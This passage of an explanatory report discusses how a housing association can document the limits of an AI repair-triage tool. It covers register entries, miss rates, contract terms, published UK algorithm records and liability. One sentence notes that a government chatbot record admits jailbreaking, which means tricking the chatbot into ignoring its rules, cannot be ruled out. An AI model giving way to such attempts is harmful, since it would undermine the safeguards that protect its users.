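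| Incident | In November 2026 the tool scored a report of a gas smell 30. The vendor's log shows that the model received our outdated 2019 policy. In the vendor's replays on version 3.4, 14 of 20 runs with the policy ranked the message as routine, and 1 of 20 without it. We removed the policy, and the vendor extended its gas filter to cover descriptions of the smell. |
| Not disclosed | The vendor's instructions, its routing rules and the data behind its 94% figure. The Head of Procurement has asked for an answer by 15 January 2027. |
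| Not yet tested | False alarms, phone requests, the miss rate since the November changes, and which part of the tool causes the wording effect. The surveyors' manager will report by 31 January 2027. |
| Not known to anyone | How the model's internal computation produces a score. We do not treat the tool's one-sentence reason as evidence of the cause. |
| What we do meanwhile | Staff read every request below 50 that mentions water, gas, smoke, electrics or an unusual smell, or that is in limited English. Surveyors check 100 other low scores a month. Staff rank phone requests themselves. Any tenant can ask a surveyor to reassess a request the same day. |
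| When we stop | Staff go back to ranking all requests if a test finds a miss rate above 5%, or if we discover a change that the vendor did not announce, until we have retested. |
| Next review | 31 January 2027, or earlier if the tool, policy or web form changes |

The old policy was still in the document store during the October test, so the 3% was measured on a slightly different tool from the one now in use. The November changes probably reduced the number of misses, but the association shouldn't claim this until it has retested.

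The association chose the 5% limit, which applies to the measured rate. If the board wanted 95% confidence that the true rate was below 5%, the October test would only just pass, with an upper bound of about 4.8%. The 5.2% in the register is higher because it is the top of a two-sided interval, which corresponds to 97.5% confidence.

### The same limits for different readers

An impact assessment concentrates on who might be harmed:

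> Tenants with limited English may wait longer for urgent repairs. In 200 paired tests, broken English lowered the rank in 18 pairs and raised it in 6. We do not know whether the model, the search or a filter causes this. Staff now read all low-scored requests in limited English, and we will repeat the test in April.

Many impact assessments also include a risk score. In the UK government's *AI Risk Management Toolkit* (2026), teams rate likelihood and impact from 1 to 5 and multiply them. A likelihood below 5% scores 1, and one above 80% scores 5. A 3% chance of missing an urgent request therefore scores 1 for any single request, but at least one miss a year is almost certain. With an impact of 4, the risk scores 4 for a single request and 20 over a year. The assessment should specify the period and number of cases, and it should never give an untested risk a likelihood of 1 just because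 nobody has seen it happen.

A board needs to know what it is deciding and what the alternative is:

> In October the tool missed about 3 in 100 urgent requests, which would mean 85 to 260 a year. Nobody, including the suppliers, can fully explain individual scores. We ask the board to approve the tool's use until 31 January, on condition that staff read low-scored requests that mention known dangers. The alternative is for staff to rank every request, but we have not yet measured whether they would miss fewer urgent ones.

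Staff need instructions more than statistics:

> A low score does not mean that a job can wait. If the message mentions gas, smoke, an unusual smell, or water near electrics, act on the message and ignore the score. Do not give a tenant the tool's reason as the reason they waited. If the tenant disagrees with the ranking, book a surveyor for the same day.

The tenant who smelled rotten eggs should get an apology and an account of what the association knows:

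> You told us about a smell near your boiler, and we wrongly treated it as routine. We use software to rank repair requests, and it gave yours 30 out of 100. It had received an old policy that we should have deleted. Our tests indicate that this made the mistake much more likely. We have removed the policy. We cannot tell you every step the software took to reach its score. If you smell gas again, call the gas emergency service immediately. If you disagree with how we rank any other repair, call us and a surveyor will decide that day.

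For the public, the association could voluntarily follow the UK's Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS), a template that central government uses to publish records of its tools:

> We use a bought AI tool to rank repair requests made online. Version 3.4 missed 12 of 400 urgent requests in October 2026. When we rewrote requests in broken English, the tool ranked them lower more often than higher. We have not yet measured false alarms or retested the tool since changes in November. We withhold the exact filter words because people could use them to jump the queue. Any tenant can ask for a surveyor's decision.

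The official guidance, *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard* (2023), advises that a record with some fields withheld and a brief explanation is better than no record. Once they have the information, most teams need three to five hours to write a record. If a supplier is reluctant, the guidance suggests going through the questions together to show that only a general description is needed.

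### Contract terms that narrow the gaps

The periods and numbers below are starting points for negotiation, and a lawyer would have to adapt the wording.

| Gap | Possible term | What limits it |
|---|---|---|
| Silent updates | The vendor gives 30 days' notice before changing the model, instructions, search or filters, and reports an emergency fix within one working day | The vendor may not know about changes at the model provider |
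| Changing versions | The vendor uses a fixed model version where one exists, saves its name with each score, and keeps the old version available for 60 days after a change | The provider may retire the version sooner |
| Missing logs | The vendor keeps the full text sent to the model, the retrieved documents, the settings and the original reply for 12 months, and supplies them within five working days | Data protection law may require a shorter period |
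| No right to test | The association may send 10,000 test requests a year through the live route and publish the results | The provider's terms may forbid some tests |
| Slow help after an incident | The vendor preserves the records within one day and runs up to 100 replays within ten working days | Replays need the original version |
| Unclear refusals | The vendor marks each item it does not supply as "withheld" or "not held" | The association can't easily check the label |

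The number of test requests is less generous than it looks. Sending 50 fixed messages ten times each month takes 6,000 a year.

The definition of a change should include adding AI to a product the association already uses. Cleary Gottlieb's *Managing AI Risk* (2026), a law firm's memo for company boards, warns that such additions may not trigger a new risk review or new contract terms. It recommends audit rights and detailed technical documentation, and notes that vendors often limit or exclude compensation for harm from AI outputs. The contract should also state who decides how personal data is used, since the DRCF, a forum of UK regulators, reports that companies buying and selling AI services do not always make this clear.

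Public buyers have obtained some of these terms. Canada's federal rules on automated decisions require departments to keep the right to access and test the proprietary software they use. In the UK, a minister told Parliament that suppliers must provide enough information for ATRS records, with exemptions for commercially sensitive material (Murray, 2025, *Public Sector*). A small landlord has less bargaining power, but several could negotiate together.

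A contract can't supply knowledge that nobody has. If the vendor promised to "explain every output", it would probably deliver more one-sentence reasons like "slow leak, no immediate hazard". A contract also can't recover a deleted log, produce training data that neither party can obtain, or guarantee that next winter's messages will resemble last winter's. It can make the vendor pay for a mistake, but the association is still accountable to the tenant.

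### Good and bad published records

Two of DWP's records describe tools much like the repair tool. The first tool flags urgent messages from people who claim Universal Credit, the UK's main working-age benefit. DWP's *Urgent Journal Messages* reports that during 2024 the tool had a precision of 15.3%, meaning about 15 of every 100 flagged messages were urgent, and a recall of 79.7%, meaning it caught about four in five urgent messages. The record adds that "low precision is expected for this rare outcome".

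Outsiders can use these figures to estimate how many urgent messages the tool misses. According to PublicTechnology's *DWP deploys algorithm for UC journals to detect risk of harm* (2025), claimants send about two million messages a month, and about 1% of the messages used to train the tool were urgent. If the proportion is the same in live messages, roughly 20,000 a month are urgent and the tool misses about 4,000 of them. Case managers still read every message, so they should still see a missed one, only later. The record also lists likely causes of error, such as non-standard spelling. It would be useful to add the tool's recall for people who write in poor English.

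The second tool scans about 25,000 letters a day for signs that somebody is vulnerable, such as a risk of suicide. DWP's *Whitemail Insights and Vulnerability Scanner*, published in November 2025, states that "No key risk was identified at any stage". The developers tested the tool on at least 15 artificial letters per theme, some public examples and two real letters, and it made no mistakes on the test set. But even if the artificial letters had been a random sample of real ones, 15 successes would be compatible with a miss rate of up to 18% for a theme at 95% confidence (1 − 0.05<sup>1/15</sup>).

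The record gives no figures for precision or recall, although it mentions that the team used both measures. It explains that the normal handling of letters continues, which is an important safeguard. The entries for the model's version, the amount of development data and the training staff need are all "N/A". A reader can't tell whether DWP didn't know these things, chose not to publish them or thought they didn't apply. DWP could have made this clear in a few more words by writing "not recorded", "withheld" or "none needed, because" followed by the reason.

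*GOV.UK Chat*, the UK Government Digital Service's record for a chatbot built on a bought model, is a mixed example. It gives the exact identifier of the Claude model used and states that "it's not possible to guarantee no jailbreaking attempts will be successful", meaning attempts to trick the chatbot into ignoring its rules. But it also describes the chatbot's accuracy as "beating industry standards" without naming a standard or giving a figure. And it says users will see which pages "have informed the answer". A correct citation doesn't show that the model relied on the page, so "which pages the chatbot lists as sources" would be safer.

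### What existing frameworks ask for

NIST made "knowledge limits" one of its four principles of explainable AI in 2021. Under this principle, a system should operate only in the conditions it was designed for, and only when its confidence in its output is high enough. In NIST's example, a bird-identification system given a picture of an apple should report that it found no bird. The repair tool should likewise return "cannot score" for a message in a language it handles badly. The association can test whether it does, but still has to document the limits that the tool doesn't detect.

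| Framework | What it asks about limits | What it leaves to the operator |
|---|---|---|
| NIST AI Risk Management Framework (2023), voluntary | Document the system's knowledge limits and any risks that the organisation will not or cannot measure | The wording, and how much risk to accept |
| ISO/IEC 42001 (2023), an international standard | Run a management system that covers impact assessments, documentation and suppliers | Evidence that a particular tool works |
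| ATRS, required in UK central government | Publish the model's version, performance, risks and safeguards | Separating the three kinds of unknown |
| Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment, required for federal automated decisions | Answer scored questions about the system's risks and safeguards, and publish the results | Checking that the answers are right |

Outside bodies can certify an organisation under ISO/IEC 42001, but the certificate covers only how the organisation manages AI. A certified vendor could still sell a tool that misses 10% of emergencies.

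Canada's questionnaire has separate questions on whether the algorithm is a trade secret and whether it is difficult to interpret or explain, which is close to the distinction between undisclosed and unknown. The answers also affect the system's risk level. If a department earns at least 80% of the available points for safeguards, the risk score falls by 15%. A raw score of 52% would become 44% (0.85 × 52), which would move the system from level III to level II. A person must make the final decision at level III but not at level II, so a department has a reason to rate its own safeguards generously.

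The UK's *AI Risk Management Toolkit* asks who needs to be able to explain a tool's outputs, whether they can, and "If not, then what is communicated?" None of these frameworks answers that last question, and the answer is what staff and tenants most need.

### Whether anyone completes these documents, and what they change

Registers with more fields often leave more of them blank. Das and Guha (2026), in *A Global Comparison of Schemas, Transparency, and Interoperability in Public-Sector AI Registers*, compared 8,368 records covering 72 countries. The US inventory had 21 of the 23 kinds of field they looked for, but on average only 54.9% of its fields were complete, while Argentina's register had five kinds, all complete. Das and Guha found a field for risks in only two registers and a field for appeals only in the US inventory. Those counts seem too low, since the UK records above have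 fields for both, but they fit a general pattern in which registers describe what a tool is more often than what could go wrong.

Das and Guha recommend that registers have a few core fields with optional modules, and that they show clearly whether missing information was never requested or an organisation failed to provide it. The association's entry could likewise start with the owner, version, miss rate and unknowns, and add more only when somebody needs it.

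A legal duty to disclose doesn't guarantee disclosure. New York City requires employers that use automated hiring tools to publish bias audits. When Wright and colleagues checked 391 employers for a 2024 study, they found audit reports from 18. The law lets employers judge whether their tools are covered, so the other 373 weren't necessarily breaking it. *Are Algorithm Registers Transparent?* (2026) cites a comparison of five jurisdictions that found that none had a legally enforceable, comprehensive disclosure standard for public-sector AI.

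The UK had published 125 ATRS records by early 2026, according to *Designing transparency for government AI*. Nobody outside the department that writes a record has to verify it, and Pi, Li and Singh (2026), in *Understanding the Role of Algorithm Registers in AI Governance Through Comparative Analysis*, found no penalty for omitting a record. They describe a 2022 record for a police tool that assesses the risk of further domestic abuse. The record lists 46 risk factors and includes a commitment to an impact assessment before deployment. By 2025 the assessment had not appeared, and the record didn't mention that the police had put the tool on hold.

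China's register has more effect on decisions, because companies can't legally launch a public AI service without registering it. They must report changes within ten working days. But the public sees only brief summaries, and Pi and colleagues could not observe how thoroughly regulators check the technical documents.

Evidence that documents improve decisions is thin. In a 2021 experiment with 23 machine-learning engineers, Karen Boyd found that those who received a document describing a dataset noticed ethical problems earlier and more often. That is encouraging, but engineers may notice a problem without fixing it. DWP said in its fairness assessment that it would retrain its fraud model, but described retraining as normal maintenance, so the assessment may not have caused it. GDS's *Working in the open* lists a March 2026 evaluation of whether ATRS records increase public understanding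 and trust, but doesn't give the result. Kim and colleagues note that most methods for evaluating AI lack evidence that they work in practice, and describe their own evidence, from two trials and six expert interviews, as early.

The association can collect its own evidence by noting each time an entry leads somebody to change a setting, run a test or refuse a renewal. If that hasn't happened after a year, the register probably isn't worth the time in its present form.

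### Whether admitting ignorance creates liability

A tenant's lawyer could obtain the register and quote the 3% miss rate in court. If the association knew about the misses and did nothing, the entry would make its position worse. The association should therefore record what it did about each limit and stick to facts. After an incident, it should take legal advice before speculating about blame.

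False confidence also creates liability. In 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) took action against Workado, which advertised its detector of AI-written text as 98% accurate. The FTC said the detector was developed for academic writing and was only 53% accurate on general text. Stating the conditions next to the figure would have avoided much of the problem. Cleary Gottlieb draws a similar lesson from US cases about facial recognition and exaggerated AI claims, in which regulators compared what companies claimed with how well they could govern and explain their tools.

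Kachalia and colleagues reported in 2010 that after the University of Michigan's health system began to disclose medical errors and offer compensation, new claims fell from 7.03 to 4.52 a month per 100,000 patient encounters. Claims were also falling elsewhere in Michigan, so disclosure may not explain the whole drop, but it evidently didn't cause a surge in claims. It is uncertain whether the same would hold for AI tools.

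### How to keep the statements from becoming boilerplate

"AI can make mistakes" is true of every tool, so it doesn't help anyone make a decision about a particular one. Critics quoted by Pi and colleagues call registers full of such statements "transparency theater". The association can test each sentence by asking whether it could appear unchanged in the entry for its rent-arrears tool. If it could, the association should add a number, a date or a specific action, or delete the sentence.

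Staff will stop reading even a specific statement, such as "we have not yet measured false alarms", if it appears in three annual reviews. Each unknown should have a deadline for its owner to resolve it or explain to the board why it is still open. People also notice a limit more easily where they need it, so the warning about low scores should appear on the screen that shows them as well as in the register.

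### When a stated limit becomes an excuse

An organisation can accurately document what it doesn't know about a tool without changing how it uses the tool. Big Brother Watch reports that many UK councils do not understand the profiling tools they use to decide how much evidence a benefit claimant must provide. It would be honest for a council to admit this in its register, but claimants would still have to find the extra documents.

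The association can prevent this by deciding in advance what happens if a question is still unanswered at its deadline. If the vendor hasn't disclosed its instructions by 15 January, for instance, staff could start reading every low-scored request, and the association could deduct the cost from the vendor's fee if the contract allows it. The association and the vendor would then both have a reason to meet the deadline. A deadline is pointless for things that nobody knows, so the association needs a permanent limit on the tool's use in those cases. It could let the score move a job up the queue but require a person to read the message before any job moves down.
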